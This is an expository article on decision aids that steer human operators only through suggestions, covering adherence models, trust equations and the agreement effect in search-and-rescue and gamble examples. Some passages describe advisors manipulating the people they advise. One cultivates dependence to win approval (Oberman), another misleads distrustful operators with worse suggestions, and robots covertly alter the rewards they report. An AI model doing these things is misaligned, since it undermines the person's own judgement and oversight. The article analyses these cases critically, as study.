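# Decision aids that influence a person's choices only through suggestions

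## An advisor that can suggest but not decide

A decision aid is a computer program that advises a person making a choice. Some aids can only make suggestions. They observe one person making the same kind of choice many times and suggest an option each time, but the person is free to ignore it. The designer judges such an aid by the reward the person's choices earn, which the aid can raise only through its suggestions.

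Search and rescue shows why an advisor that can suggest but not decide is useful. *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) describes a mission to find a lost person. The operator, the human who makes every final choice, must keep assigning tasks to drones and searchers on foot across a map of sectors. Software can help, for instance by computing where a lost walker has probably gone. But all software has faults, and an operator who defers to it too readily wastes the first-hand experience of rescue professionals, while one who ignores it may lose information that matters to the search. The operator therefore decides each assignment, and the aid influences that decision only when its suggestions are convincing.

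Each assignment is one trial, and it has four steps:

1. The operator picks a task without any input from the aid. This is the initial choice.
2. The aid suggests a task, which may or may not be the same one.
3. The operator keeps the initial choice or switches to the suggestion. Whatever comes out of this step is the final choice.
4. The searcher carries out the final choice, and a reward arrives. In the search case the reward is the information gained about where the person is.

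Then the next trial begins. The number of trials over which the aid adds up reward is its horizon.

Other accounts of machine advice leave out the initial choice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) start their cycle with the machine's recommendation, and the person responds to that. Without a record of the initial choice, nobody can tell whether a suggestion that the person carried out changed anything, because the person might have done the same thing anyway. The operator does not have to announce the initial choice if the aid can predict it. In the algorithm of Heintzman and Williams, the aid works from the prediction of a neural network trained on people's past choices. A matching suggestion is one that equals the choice the operator has made or the choice the aid predicts.

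### Two gambles

Heintzman and Williams illustrate the operator's problem with two gambles. Option A has a 25% chance of paying 3 points, and option B has a 20% chance of paying 4 points. Otherwise, each pays nothing. The expected reward, which is the prize multiplied by its probability, is 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B. B is therefore the expected-optimal option, the one with the highest expected reward given the information the aid has. In the search case, A might be a slow, methodical sweep of a small area and B a quick pass over a large one, with a higher risk of missing the person.

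An operator who prefers A is not necessarily being foolish. B yields nothing on four trials out of five, so five trials in a row will all yield nothing about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Davis, Weisbrod and colleagues (1975), in *Adaptive Computer Aiding in Dynamic Decision Processes*, note that people often change tactics based on the last four or five outcomes, which is usually too small a sample when chance plays a large part.

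Seeing both payoffs after every trial does not help the operator much either. Suppose the two payoffs are independent. Neither option pays on 60% of trials, and each option pays more than the other on 20%. B's advantage comes entirely from the 5% of trials on which both options pay and B pays one point more. Over 25 trials, always choosing B yields 20 points on average and always choosing A yields 18.75, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 10 points. It would take nearly 7,000 trials for the expected gap to reach twice its standard deviation. An operator who does not know the odds cannot realistically learn from experience that B is better, or that an aid recommending B is right.

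In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed 25 students the odds for this pair of gambles. Another 25 saw only two buttons and could click each as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose B, compared with 44% of those who sampled. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance. The split among the samplers is more informative. Of the 18 who had seen B pay less often than its odds implied, 6 chose it, compared with 5 of the 7 who had seen it pay at least as often as expected. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. Across the study's six problems, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

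One might hope that printing the odds on the screen would settle the matter. It probably would not. The choices that Heintzman and Williams used to test their aid come from a large experiment reported by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. In it 926 people each played 30 games of 25 trials. They read a description of both gambles (in some games without the odds for B), and from the sixth trial on they also saw what each option had just paid. Plonsky and colleagues point out that such feedback strongly affects what people choose even when it adds nothing for someone who understands and believes the description. (Their participants were mostly undergraduates at two Israeli universities, although Heintzman and Williams describe them as workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.)

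### When a suggestion earns something

The aid in this example can gain 0.05 points on a trial, and only in one way. These are all the cases:

| Initial choice | Suggestion | Operator's response | Final choice | Expected reward | Change due to the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | switches | B | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| A | B | keeps A | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | A | nothing to decide | A | 0.75 | 0 |
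| B | B | nothing to decide | B | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | A | switches | A | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| B | A | keeps B | B | 0.80 | 0 |

The aid improves a decision only when the operator is about to choose the worse option, the aid suggests the better one, and the operator accepts the suggestion. It has no effect if the operator has already picked B, the better option, or has picked A and ignores the advice.

How often that happens depends on the operator's baseline policy, meaning what the operator would do without the aid, and adherence level, the probability that the operator follows the suggestion instead of making the usual choice. An operator whose baseline policy is to choose A on 60% of trials averages 0.77 points. If an aid suggests B every time and the operator's adherence level is 50%, the average rises by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.015 points per trial, to 0.785. At full adherence it would reach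 0.80, and at zero adherence it would stay at 0.77 no matter how good the advice was.

A more capable aid does not guarantee better final choices. Capability here means how good the aid is at the task, not how good the operator believes it is. Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to label objects with the help of a program that was right 80% of the time, and the workers gradually learned which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the session, the researchers swapped in a version that was right 85% of the time but erred on some objects the old version had handled correctly. The workers then scored lower than they would have with the old version, because what they had learned about when to trust the program was out of date.

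An always-best aid suggests the expected-optimal option on every trial. Heintzman and Williams call it "myopic" because it ignores how a suggestion on one trial affects the operator's response to later suggestions. If adherence were fixed, no other rule could do better, because suggesting A never raises the reward of the current trial. The argument for using another rule depends on reliance, the operator's disposition on a given trial to let the aid's suggestion determine the choice. Reliance may change from trial to trial, and it may depend on whether the aid has recently agreed with the operator. The resulting change in later reliance is the agreement effect.

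When the operator favours A, an agreement effect can make it worthwhile for the aid to suggest A too. Doing so adds no points on that trial and gives up the chance that the operator would have switched to B, but it may make the operator more likely to follow the aid later. In the running example, raising adherence from 50% to 80% would increase the aid's contribution from 0.015 to 0.024 points per trial on the trials where it suggests B. Whether that gain outweighs the lost chances depends on the size and duration of the agreement effect and on how many trials remain. Heintzman and Williams's aid follows a simple version of this idea. It suggests the expected-optimal option when it estimates that the operator will rely on it, and otherwise suggests the option it predicts the operator will choose.

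Their tests cannot show that real operators respond this way. People made the initial choices, but a set of equations determined whether each simulated operator relied on the aid, and Heintzman and Williams built the agreement effect into those equations as an assumption. Earlier research on how agreement sways opinion gave them some grounds for this assumption.

### Earlier systems

In the 1970s Perceptronics, a Californian company under contract to the US Department of Defense, developed an aid of roughly this kind called ADDAM, the Adaptive Dynamic Decision Aiding Mechanism. Its operators tracked a simulated trawler and an iceberg across a five-by-five grid of ocean by placing sensors that differed in cost and in how often they gave false alarms. ADDAM predicted each placement from a model of what the operator valued, and adjusted the values in the model when a prediction was wrong. After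 three training sessions it began to recommend the placements that scored highest on those values, and the operator accepted, rejected or modified each one.

*Adaptive Computer Aiding in Dynamic Decision Processes* (Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues, 1974) reports a study of nine students in which the trained model predicted at least 95% of the sensor placements made by unaided operators. Three students who received recommendations, and were told that these came from their own past behaviour, acted far more consistently with the model than the others did. Three more received recommendations with no explanation. On average they were no more consistent than the students who had no aid, and they varied much more among themselves. With only three students in each group, this is at best suggestive evidence that the explanation mattered.

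A larger study followed, with twelve men from US Naval Reserve units, six of them aided. Davis and colleagues reported that in the test session the aided operators completed an average of 61 task cycles, against 47 for the unaided operators, and that their decisions fell short of the best available by an average of 42 units, against 1,247. One unaided operator with a shortfall of 5,397 accounts for much of that gap, though without him the unaided average would still be about 417. The bigger problem is that the study measured the shortfall against the placements that ADDAM itself recommended, so an operator who accepted every recommendation would have a shortfall of zero whether or not he found the trawler. The result therefore shows that people accepted the advice, but not that the advice was good. Weisbrod and colleagues had already conceded that an operator's biases could enter the learned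 values.

ADDAM also avoided the conflict between agreeing with the operator and advising well, because it judged options by the operator's own values. Its recommendation was usually close to what the operator would have done. An aid that maximises an outside reward, such as points or information about a lost person, can face this conflict.

*Integrating human and robot decision-making dynamics with feedback*, by Cao, Stewart and Leonard (2008), studies a problem with an outside reward. A human supervisor assigns twenty robots, one at a time, either to explore a field or to exploit their current spot, and after each assignment the robot reports how much it expects to collect. The reward for each role depends on how many robots already have it. Psychologists had found that people in such two-option tasks drift towards the mix at which both options give the same reward, which may not be the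 mix with the highest overall reward. With one set of reward curves from the paper, the supervisor would settle on assigning robots to explore about 35% of the time, for an average reward of 0.43, while an even split would give 0.46.

Cao and colleagues proposed having the robots gradually alter the rewards they report until the supervisor's habits lead to the better mix. This differs from a suggestion, which a supervisor can see and turn down, because nothing in an altered report shows that anyone is offering advice. The paper is purely theoretical. It proves where a supervisor who follows a simple rule (repeat the last choice unless the reward has just fallen) will end up, but no human supervisor tried the altered feedback.

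The closest earlier work on this problem is a 2010 experiment by Gibson, Jun and Zhu, *With a Little Help from the Computer*, in which 112 undergraduates each made 150 choices between two simulated slot machines. One machine paid steady, moderate amounts averaging 35.2 points. The other alternated between high and low payments and averaged 50.5, but the researchers had designed it to look worse. A standard learning algorithm tracked every pull and could affect the outcome only by suggesting a machine. Some participants received only suggestions, some also received the supporting statistics, and some received neither.

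The suggestions did not help, although they were well worth following, since the better machine gave about 15 points more per pull. Participants who received bare suggestions did slightly worse than those left alone, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

A fourth group used an aid designed to allow for disobedience. When a participant's last response implied that they were less than 50% likely to agree, the program recommended the machine it rated as worse, so that doing the opposite would lead them to the better one. This reverse psychology brought no significant improvement either. The rule optimized only the current pull, without accounting for how a deliberately bad suggestion might affect the participant's willingness to follow the next one.

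## Stating the goal as reward over many trials

Heintzman and Williams give their aid a goal that spans the whole series of trials, not just the current one. It has to choose one suggestion per trial so as to maximise the total

Σᵢ R(fᵢ, Vᵢ), summed over i = 0, …, K.

The symbols have these meanings:

- i numbers the trials, and K is how many there are. The aid knows K in advance.
- Vᵢ is the situation on trial i, written as a list of numbers. For the two gambles it holds six: a high payoff, a low payoff and a probability for each option. In a search it would hold the probabilities of the lost person being in each sector.
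- fᵢ is the final choice. (Heintzman and Williams write it as a starred h, with plain h for the initial choice.) It equals the suggestion if the operator relies on the aid on that trial, and the initial choice if not.
- R is the reward that the final choice earns in that situation.

The suggestion itself, aᵢ, appears nowhere in the sum. It matters only through its effect on fᵢ.

As printed, the formula cannot be maximised, because every term in it is random. The reward is a draw from a gamble, and whether the operator relies on the aid depends partly on noise. With hindsight, the best suggestion would have been A on the 20% of trials where A paid and B did not, but no aid can know in advance which trials those will be. What it can maximise is the expectation of the sum, meaning its average over everything that might happen. (A sum from 0 to K also has K + 1 terms, one more than the number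 of trials.)

Heintzman and Williams describe the solution as a set of suggestions, one for each trial. A list drawn up beforehand would waste information, since the aid can see whether the operator took the last suggestion. The aid should therefore choose a policy, a rule that turns everything observed so far into the next suggestion. Their algorithm does in fact work this way. The corrected goal is to find the policy that maximises

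E[ Σᵢ R(fᵢ, Vᵢ) ], summed over i = 1, …, K,

where E stands for the expectation.

In *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024) state their goal in this form and add a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every trial of delay. With a factor of 0.5, a point on the next trial counts half as much as a point now, while with 0.99, a point 100 trials away still counts for more than a third as much. When there is no fixed last trial, the discount factor replaces the horizon in limiting how much later trials count.

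Heintzman and Williams's algorithm differs from their goal in a less visible way. It treats as optimal the option more likely to have paid more in total by the end of the game, which may not be the option with the higher expected reward. Suppose X pays 1 point for certain and Y pays 100 points with a probability of 2%. Over 25 trials, X pays more in total about 60% of the time, but Y pays 50 points on average and X pays 25. An aid built to maximise expected total reward should suggest Y.

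### The aid's problem as a decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of repeated choice when one choice can affect the next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

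The aid's actions are its suggestions. Its state must include both the situation Vᵢ and whatever about the operator determines the response. In a search, both parts change from trial to trial, since sweeping a sector changes the odds of where the missing person is. In the gambles, the odds stay the same for all 25 trials and one draw has no effect on the next, so earlier trials can affect later ones only through the operator.

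In Heintzman and Williams's model, the operator's reliance depends on an internal number that the aid cannot observe. The aid can observe only whether the operator took the suggestion, and not even that when the suggestion matches what the operator would have chosen anyway. Because this part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the decision maker has to infer the state from indirect signs.

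Dave and colleagues prove that advising a person has exactly this form, given a model of how the person's internal state changes and how it affects their actions. The usual way to handle a hidden state is to keep a belief, a probability for each state it might be in, and to update it after every observation. They show that the aid loses nothing by keeping two separate beliefs, one about the outside system and one about the person. (Their printed rule for updating the second belief leaves out what the person has just done, which is the best evidence available. The simulation in the same paper does use it.)

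The result depends on having a good model of the person. Dave and colleagues also bound the reward lost by using an approximate model, but the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a horizon of about ten steps, the bound can exceed the largest possible total reward unless the model's predicted probabilities are within roughly three percentage points of the true ones.

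### One number for adherence

A simpler model replaces the hidden state with a single known number, the adherence level θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use it to blend the suggestion with the baseline policy:

effective policy = θ × suggestion + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

The effective policy gives the probability of each final choice. For the operator who chooses A on 60% of trials and has an adherence level of 0.5, suggesting B raises the probability that the final choice is B from 0.4 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

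Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best suggestions for an operator who follows each one with a fixed probability θ are still the best if that probability varies at random around θ, independently from one period to the next. The same suggestions are also best if the operator picks the most damaging probability between θ and 1 every time. A designer who knows only a range for θ can therefore get the best worst-case result by planning for the lowest value in that range.

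To find the best suggestions, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward available now plus the discounted value of the states that may follow:

v(s) = max over a of [ θ × Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, baseline) ]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ × (average of v over the states that may follow s if the final choice is a)

Here s is the current state, a is the suggested option, r is the expected immediate reward and λ is the discount factor. Q(s, baseline) is the average of Q(s, a) over the choices the operator would make without the aid. Because v appears on both sides of the equation, it already allows for the operator ignoring some later suggestions.

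The equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary decision process in which the aid acts directly. The only difference is that the rewards and the transition probabilities are blends:

r′(s, a) = θ × r(s, a) + (1 − θ) × r(s, baseline)

P′(s, a) = θ × P(s, a) + (1 − θ) × P(s, baseline)

In the gambles with θ = 0.5, suggesting B has a blended reward of 0.785 and suggesting A has 0.76. Once the designer has made this substitution, standard methods apply. Value iteration, for example, starts from any guess at v and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. The result is a fixed table with one suggestion per state, and finding it takes no more work than finding the best decisions for an operator who always obeys.

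### How good decisions can make bad advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a five-state process to show the danger of ignoring θ. The process starts in state 1, and once it reaches state 4 or 5, it stays there.

| State | Reward per step | Baseline moves to | Aid suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | stays | stays |
| 5 | 0 | stays | stays |

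State 2 might stand for a new treatment that a doctor does not normally prescribe and would follow up badly. With a discount factor of 0.5, reaching state 4 after two moves is worth 0.5 in total, and passing through state 2 on the way adds 0.05. The baseline therefore returns 0.5, and an operator who always obeys the aid gets 0.55.

An operator who obeys only sometimes can end up in state 5. Both routes to state 4 require consistency: the operator must follow both suggestions, which has probability θ², or neither, which has probability (1 − θ)². The expected return is

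0.05θ + 0.5 × [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

At θ = 0.5 this comes to 0.275, little more than half of what the operator would earn without the aid. The aid lowers the reward at every adherence level between 0 and 0.95.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a breakpoint of 0.9, for a different aid. In state 3, the aid in the table sends the operator to the worthless state 5. An operator who always obeys never reaches state 3, so this mistake doesn't lower the return at θ = 1. If the aid suggests state 4 in state 3 instead, the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9). That is 0.4 at θ = 0.5, and it beats the baseline only when θ is above 0.9. Below that, the best an aid can do is suggest the baseline and leave the return at 0.5. Of the 0.225 lost by the aid in the table at θ = 0.5, 0.125 came from the bad advice in state 3 and the rest from partial adherence.

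The harm also depends on the operator mixing the two policies within a single run. Suppose the operator instead chooses at random at the start, with equal probability, to follow the aid or ignore it for the whole run. The average return is then 0.525, halfway between the returns of the two policies. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best suggestions for such an operator are the decisions that would be best if always followed. Two operators who follow the same share of suggestions can therefore need different advice.

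For any adherence level θ strictly between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can construct a process in which suggesting the best decisions leaves the operator worse off than the baseline by any chosen amount. (Their proof uses the aid with the bad advice in state 3, but it also works with the corrected aid.) An aid that takes θ into account never does worse than the baseline, and its return never falls as θ rises, because an aid with a more compliant operator can reproduce the result for a less compliant one by sometimes suggesting the baseline. Both guarantees assume that the designer has the right values for θ and the baseline.

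Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also computed losses in a standard maintenance problem, because worst cases are a poor guide to typical losses. A machine wears through eight conditions, the last of which is a breakdown. It earns 20 per period while it works, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair, and nothing while broken. For an operator who always obeys, the best policy is to start repairing at the fifth condition. If the operator's baseline is never to repair, suggesting that policy loses up to 13.34% of the return that adherence-aware suggestions would earn. The loss disappears once θ reaches 0.88. If the baseline is the more sensible one of repairing the machine after it breaks down, the largest loss is 4.01%.

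A model of drug dosing shows the same sensitivity to the baseline. Ignoring partial adherence reduces performance by up to 6.52% if the low dose is the baseline, and by almost nothing if the high dose is. These are calculations on stylised problems, with no human operators. Still, before deployment, a designer can easily compute the return of the planned suggestions at several values of θ and check whether it ever drops below the baseline.

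### When there is no trade-off

In the Bellman equation, the baseline term does not depend on the suggestion, so the best suggestion is the option with the highest Q(s, a). The adherence level affects which option that is only through v, the value of later states. If the final choice does not influence which state comes next, that part of Q is the same for every option, and the best suggestion is the one with the highest immediate expected reward, whatever the adherence level.

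When trials are independent and adherence is fixed, an aid that can only suggest should always suggest the option with the highest expected reward. If the person follows only some of its suggestions, the aid can achieve less, but its best suggestion stays the same. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a doctor who treats a sequence of unrelated patients.

In the gambles, suggesting B earns 0.05θ points more per trial than suggesting A. The gain is only 0.005 points at θ = 0.1, but it is never negative, so low adherence alone is no reason to suggest what the operator already favours. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet state at one point that the baseline is always an optimal suggestion when θ is close enough to zero. The gambles are a counterexample, because B is strictly better at any θ above zero. At exactly zero, all suggestions are equally good because none has any effect.

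The matching suggestions in Heintzman and Williams's rule are therefore justified only if there is an agreement effect. Even the slightest effect is enough if the person is certain to ignore the aid, but otherwise the effect must be larger.

The conditions also require adherence to be the same for every option, as well as on every trial. Suppose an operator is about to choose A, worth 0.75 points, and would accept a suggestion of B, worth 0.80, 10% of the time and a suggestion of C, worth 0.78, half of the time. Suggesting B adds 0.005 points on average and suggesting C adds 0.015, so the second-best option is the better suggestion even on a single trial. This problem cannot arise with only two options. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to let adherence vary between options, since a doctor may well accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one.

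The operator must also either follow the suggestion or fall back on the baseline. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) drops that restriction and lets the action depend on the suggestion in any way. For example, a driver may only roughly follow a recommended acceleration, so the best suggestion may not be the acceleration the designer wants.

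Apart from these cases, a trade-off can arise only if a suggestion affects later trials. It can do so through the outside world, as in the five-state process and the search, where the final choice changes the situation the operator faces next. It can also do so through the operator, whose later adherence or baseline policy may shift in response to the aid's suggestions. The agreement effect works in this second way, and it is the only link between trials that Heintzman and Williams build into the gambles.

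Grand-Clément and Pauphilet chose not to model changes in adherence. They suspect that doing so would make problems with many stages intractable, and they warn that any particular rule for how θ changes may be wrong. Dave and colleagues do model such changes. They simulate a "lazy" machine operator who carries out a major repair when the aid suggests one, but loses motivation and almost always keeps the machine producing on the next step, whatever the aid suggests. The operator never carries out minor repairs.

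Over a horizon of 10, an aid that had learned to predict this behaviour earned a reward of 8.22, while an aid designed as if it controlled the machine directly earned 2.76. Over a horizon of 20, they earned 14.47 and 0.73. The experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the lost motivation and how much from the ignored minor repairs. Under another reward scheme, which made the troublesome suggestions less attractive to begin with, the two aids did about equally well.

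Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, study health apps that recommend a daily treatment. In their model, a patient's willingness to comply depends on what the app has recommended and whether the patient complied. A recommendation can be a burden even if the patient ignores it, and complying can be tiring or can build a habit. They fitted the model to data from a trial of a programme to reduce sitting at work, then used the fitted model to generate synthetic patients. For some types of patient, planning ahead brought little benefit over choosing the best treatment for the day. For others it helped a good deal, and in the worst cases their planning method's shortfall from the ideal was only a half to a third of the next-best method's.

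### Whose reward

Someone has to choose R, and the choice can reverse the advice. In the gambles, R is the number of points. Suppose the operator dislikes risk and values a prize at the square root of its points. A is then worth 0.25 × √3, or 0.43, and B is worth 0.20 × √4, or 0.40. By the operator's own standard, A is the better option, and an aid that persuades them to switch to B makes them worse off.

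In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) describe an assistant that maximises the reward of the person it advises, such as an architect with a new client and a goal that is hard to put into words. The assistant does not know this reward and has to infer it from what the person does, including which suggestions they reject. It also has to infer the person's biases. Inferring both is difficult because the person may reject a suggestion either because they want something else or because they are making a mistake. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work showing that observation cannot always distinguish the two.

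Heintzman and Williams avoid the difficulty by defining the reward independently of the operator, as information gained about the lost person. This is easy to defend for a search, because the mission's purpose does not depend on the operator's preferences. But if R counts only information, the danger of sending a tired searcher onto steep ground at dusk does not lower the reward, and an operator who refuses to send them appears to rely on the aid too little.

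Something similar may have happened in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of workers who overrode it. Some chose smaller boxes because they could see that an item would fold or compress, information the algorithm lacked. Others chose larger ones, perhaps to save themselves effort at the company's expense. The first group pursued the same goal with better information, while the second may have had a different goal. The adherence level does not distinguish between them.

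A designer should therefore declare whose reward R is, and what it leaves out, before anyone measures whether the aid "works". The declaration matters more for an aid that plans over many trials, because such an aid may give up reward today in order to gain influence over later choices. Whether that influence benefits the operator depends on R. (An aid may also serve someone with goals that conflict with the operator's, and then the operator has good reason to discount its suggestions.)

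Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how a harmless-looking reward, the person's approval in each round, can lead an advisor to make the person more reliant on it. The model uses the same mixture of advice and baseline, except that the advisor's messages can raise the weight on the advice. That weight fades again when the advisor stops cultivating it. If the horizon is short, the advisor's best policy is simply to answer. Beyond a certain length, it does better by first spending effort on making the person more reliant. In one worked example, the best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what the aid is rewarded for and over how many trials to tell which policy to expect.

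## Modelling how the operator responds to suggestions

The argument for matching suggestions relies on the agreement effect, so it depends on a model of how agreement changes the operator's later responses and on whether real people behave as the model assumes.

### The reliance equations

Heintzman and Williams base their model on decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up gradually and becomes a choice when it crosses a threshold. In 2006 Gao and Lee extended the theory to people who supervise automated systems and must keep deciding whether to rely on them. The version by Heintzman and Williams tracks two numbers. Belief is how capable the operator thinks the aid is. The reliance value is how inclined the operator is to let the aid decide. After each trial they change as follows:

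new belief = belief + b₁ × (capability − belief) ± b₂ × (1 − belief)

new reliance value = (1 − s) × reliance value + s × new belief + noise

The sign before b₂ is plus if the suggestion matched the initial choice and minus if it did not. The operator carries out the suggestion if the reliance value is at or above a threshold, and otherwise keeps the initial choice.

- b₁ sets how fast belief moves towards the aid's true capability. It stands for how clearly the interface displays that capability.
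- b₂ sets the size of the agreement effect. Heintzman and Williams added this term themselves.
- s sets how strongly the latest belief affects the reliance value.

For their simulated operators, they drew b₁ and b₂ from the range 0.01 to 0.05, s from 0.1 to 0.9, and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

Suppose belief is 0.5, capability is 0.7, b₁ is 0.02 and b₂ is 0.03. The capability term adds 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. The agreement term adds or subtracts 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.015, so in this example agreement affects belief almost four times as much as the aid's capability does. Belief rises to 0.519 after agreement and falls to 0.489 after disagreement.

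If the aid keeps agreeing, belief passes 0.6 on the sixth trial. Without the agreement term that would take 35 trials. The reliance value lags behind. Starting from 0.5 and ignoring the noise, it reaches 0.6 after seven agreements if s is 0.5, and after fourteen if s is 0.1. (Heintzman and Williams call s "inertia" and report slightly slower convergence when it is high. In the equation as printed, a higher s makes the reliance value follow belief faster.)

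The model has two limitations. First, it does not include payoffs, so the operator's opinion of an aid does not fall even if its last five suggestions all paid nothing, although recent payoffs influenced the people whose choices the simulation uses. Second, it defines capability for the gambles as the probability that the suggested option will have paid more in total by the end of the game, which depends on the odds and the number of trials left, not on the aid's record. Read literally, this definition gives the aid a capability of only 0.2 when one trial is left in the running example, because that is the chance that B pays more than A, even though the aid's advice is as sound as it was on the first trial.

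### Belief without a floor

A more serious defect is that the agreement term multiplies b₂ by (1 − belief) whether belief is rising or falling. This makes sense when belief is rising, since it has less room to grow as it nears 1. But when belief is falling, each disagreement reduces it by more the lower it already is.

If b₂ exceeds b₁, nothing stops the fall. Under constant disagreement, the change in belief on each trial is

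b₁ × capability − b₂ + (b₂ − b₁) × belief.

With the values above, the change in belief after each disagreement is −0.016 + 0.01 × belief, which is negative for any belief below 1.6. Belief starts at 0.5, drops below zero on the 38th disagreement and is about −1.4 after 100. When b₁ and b₂ are equal, belief falls by the same amount on every trial, again without limit. Since Heintzman and Williams drew both parameters from the same range, b₂ should exceed b₁ for about half of their simulated operators.

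An operator and an aid seldom disagree on every trial, so it helps to know what happens at other rates. If agreement occurs at random with a fixed probability, average belief in this example settles as follows:

| Share of trials with agreement | Long-run average belief |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | −2.00 |
| one in six or fewer | falls without limit |

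If the operator picks A on 60% of trials, an aid that always suggests the best option matches the operator's choice on the other 40%. The operator's belief about the aid's capability then averages 0.57, so an operator with a threshold of 0.6 will usually ignore the aid even though its capability is 0.7. At the other end of the table, an aid that always matches the operator's choice raises this belief to 0.88, well above its true capability. Heintzman and Williams warn against showing the operator an inflated capability figure, because their aim is appropriate reliance, but constant matching inflates the operator's belief even without such a figure.

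The defect also biases any comparison between the two kinds of aid. Frequent disagreement penalizes an always-best aid too heavily, and once belief is very low, a single match raises it implausibly far. A simple fix is to subtract b₂ × belief after a disagreement and change nothing else. At a belief of 0.5 the result is still 0.489, but belief now stays between 0 and 1, and constant disagreement lowers it to 0.28.

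### Models without an agreement effect

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) let trust depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. In their example, a person and a robot search a series of sites. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The search then reveals whether there was a threat.

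They describe trust by a Beta distribution, a spread of probability over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β), and in their simulations this is also the probability that the person follows the recommendation. A success adds a fixed weight to α and a failure adds another to β. (The printed update appears to have the two cases the wrong way round.)

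Suppose α and β both start at 5, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 2 to β. Trust starts at 0.5, rises to 6/11, or 0.55, after a success and falls to 5/12, or 0.42, after a failure. If α and β both start at 50, the same success raises trust only to 0.505. The model can thus represent two familiar patterns, in which trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success and changes less as experience accumulates. It also keeps trust between 0 and 1 without a separate correction.

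Agreement has no effect of its own here, so a matching suggestion that turns out badly lowers trust like any other bad suggestion. However, suggesting the worse option could still sometimes build more trust. In the gambles, an operator might count a suggestion as a success whenever it pays something. A pays 25% of the time and B 20%, so suggesting A would then build more trust even though B is worth more on average. The operator's definition of success therefore matters as much as the form of the equation.

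The fixed-adherence model is simpler still, because nothing the aid does changes the probability that the operator follows it.

| Model | What changes later reliance | What a match does for later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Heintzman and Williams | Capability shown to the operator; agreement | Raises reliance, even if the advice was poor |
| Beta trust | Successes and failures | Nothing beyond the effect of the outcome |
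| Fixed adherence | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the fixed-adherence model, the aid should suggest B on every trial of the gambles, so a designer who wants it to suggest A needs evidence for one of the other two models.

### Operators who ignore the aid and operators who reverse it

A model of trust also needs a rule for what a distrustful operator does. Guo and colleagues compare two rules. In their disuse model, the operator ignores the aid and falls back on their own judgement, as the operators simulated by Heintzman and Williams do. Under the other rule, the operator does the opposite of what the aid recommends.

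The difference matters a great deal. Take an operator who would choose A on 60% of trials without the aid and who follows a suggestion with a probability of only 0.2. The chance that the final choice is B, the better option, is:

| Operator | Aid suggests B | Aid suggests A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Reversing | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If an operator who doesn't follow a suggestion simply ignores it, suggesting B is right however low trust falls. If the operator does the opposite instead, the aid does better on the current trial by suggesting A whenever the probability of being followed is below one half. An aid that plans for this second kind of operator may learn to mislead them by suggesting the worse option.

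Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but their own study is a simulation. The evidence on advice from machines suggests that people who don't follow it ignore it rather than do the opposite. Gibson, Jun and Zhu's slot-machine program, which assumed reversal, brought no significant improvement. Reversal would show more clearly if people abandoned a choice after hearing the aid recommend it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had 50 people judge 15 images of skin lesions each, before and after seeing a program's verdict. When the program agreed with their first judgement, people changed it in only 6 of 375 cases. These participants mostly reported some trust in AI, so the result cannot rule out reversal among people who deeply distrust an aid. Reversal is still a poor default assumption, particularly where the operator has committed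 to an initial choice, or where there are more than two options and the opposite of a suggestion is unclear.

### Does agreement make people switch later?

When an aid agrees with a person's choice, it can make them surer of that choice, make them like the aid more, and make them more willing to switch to its suggestion on a later trial when the two disagree. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the last is a reason for having the aid match the person's choice.

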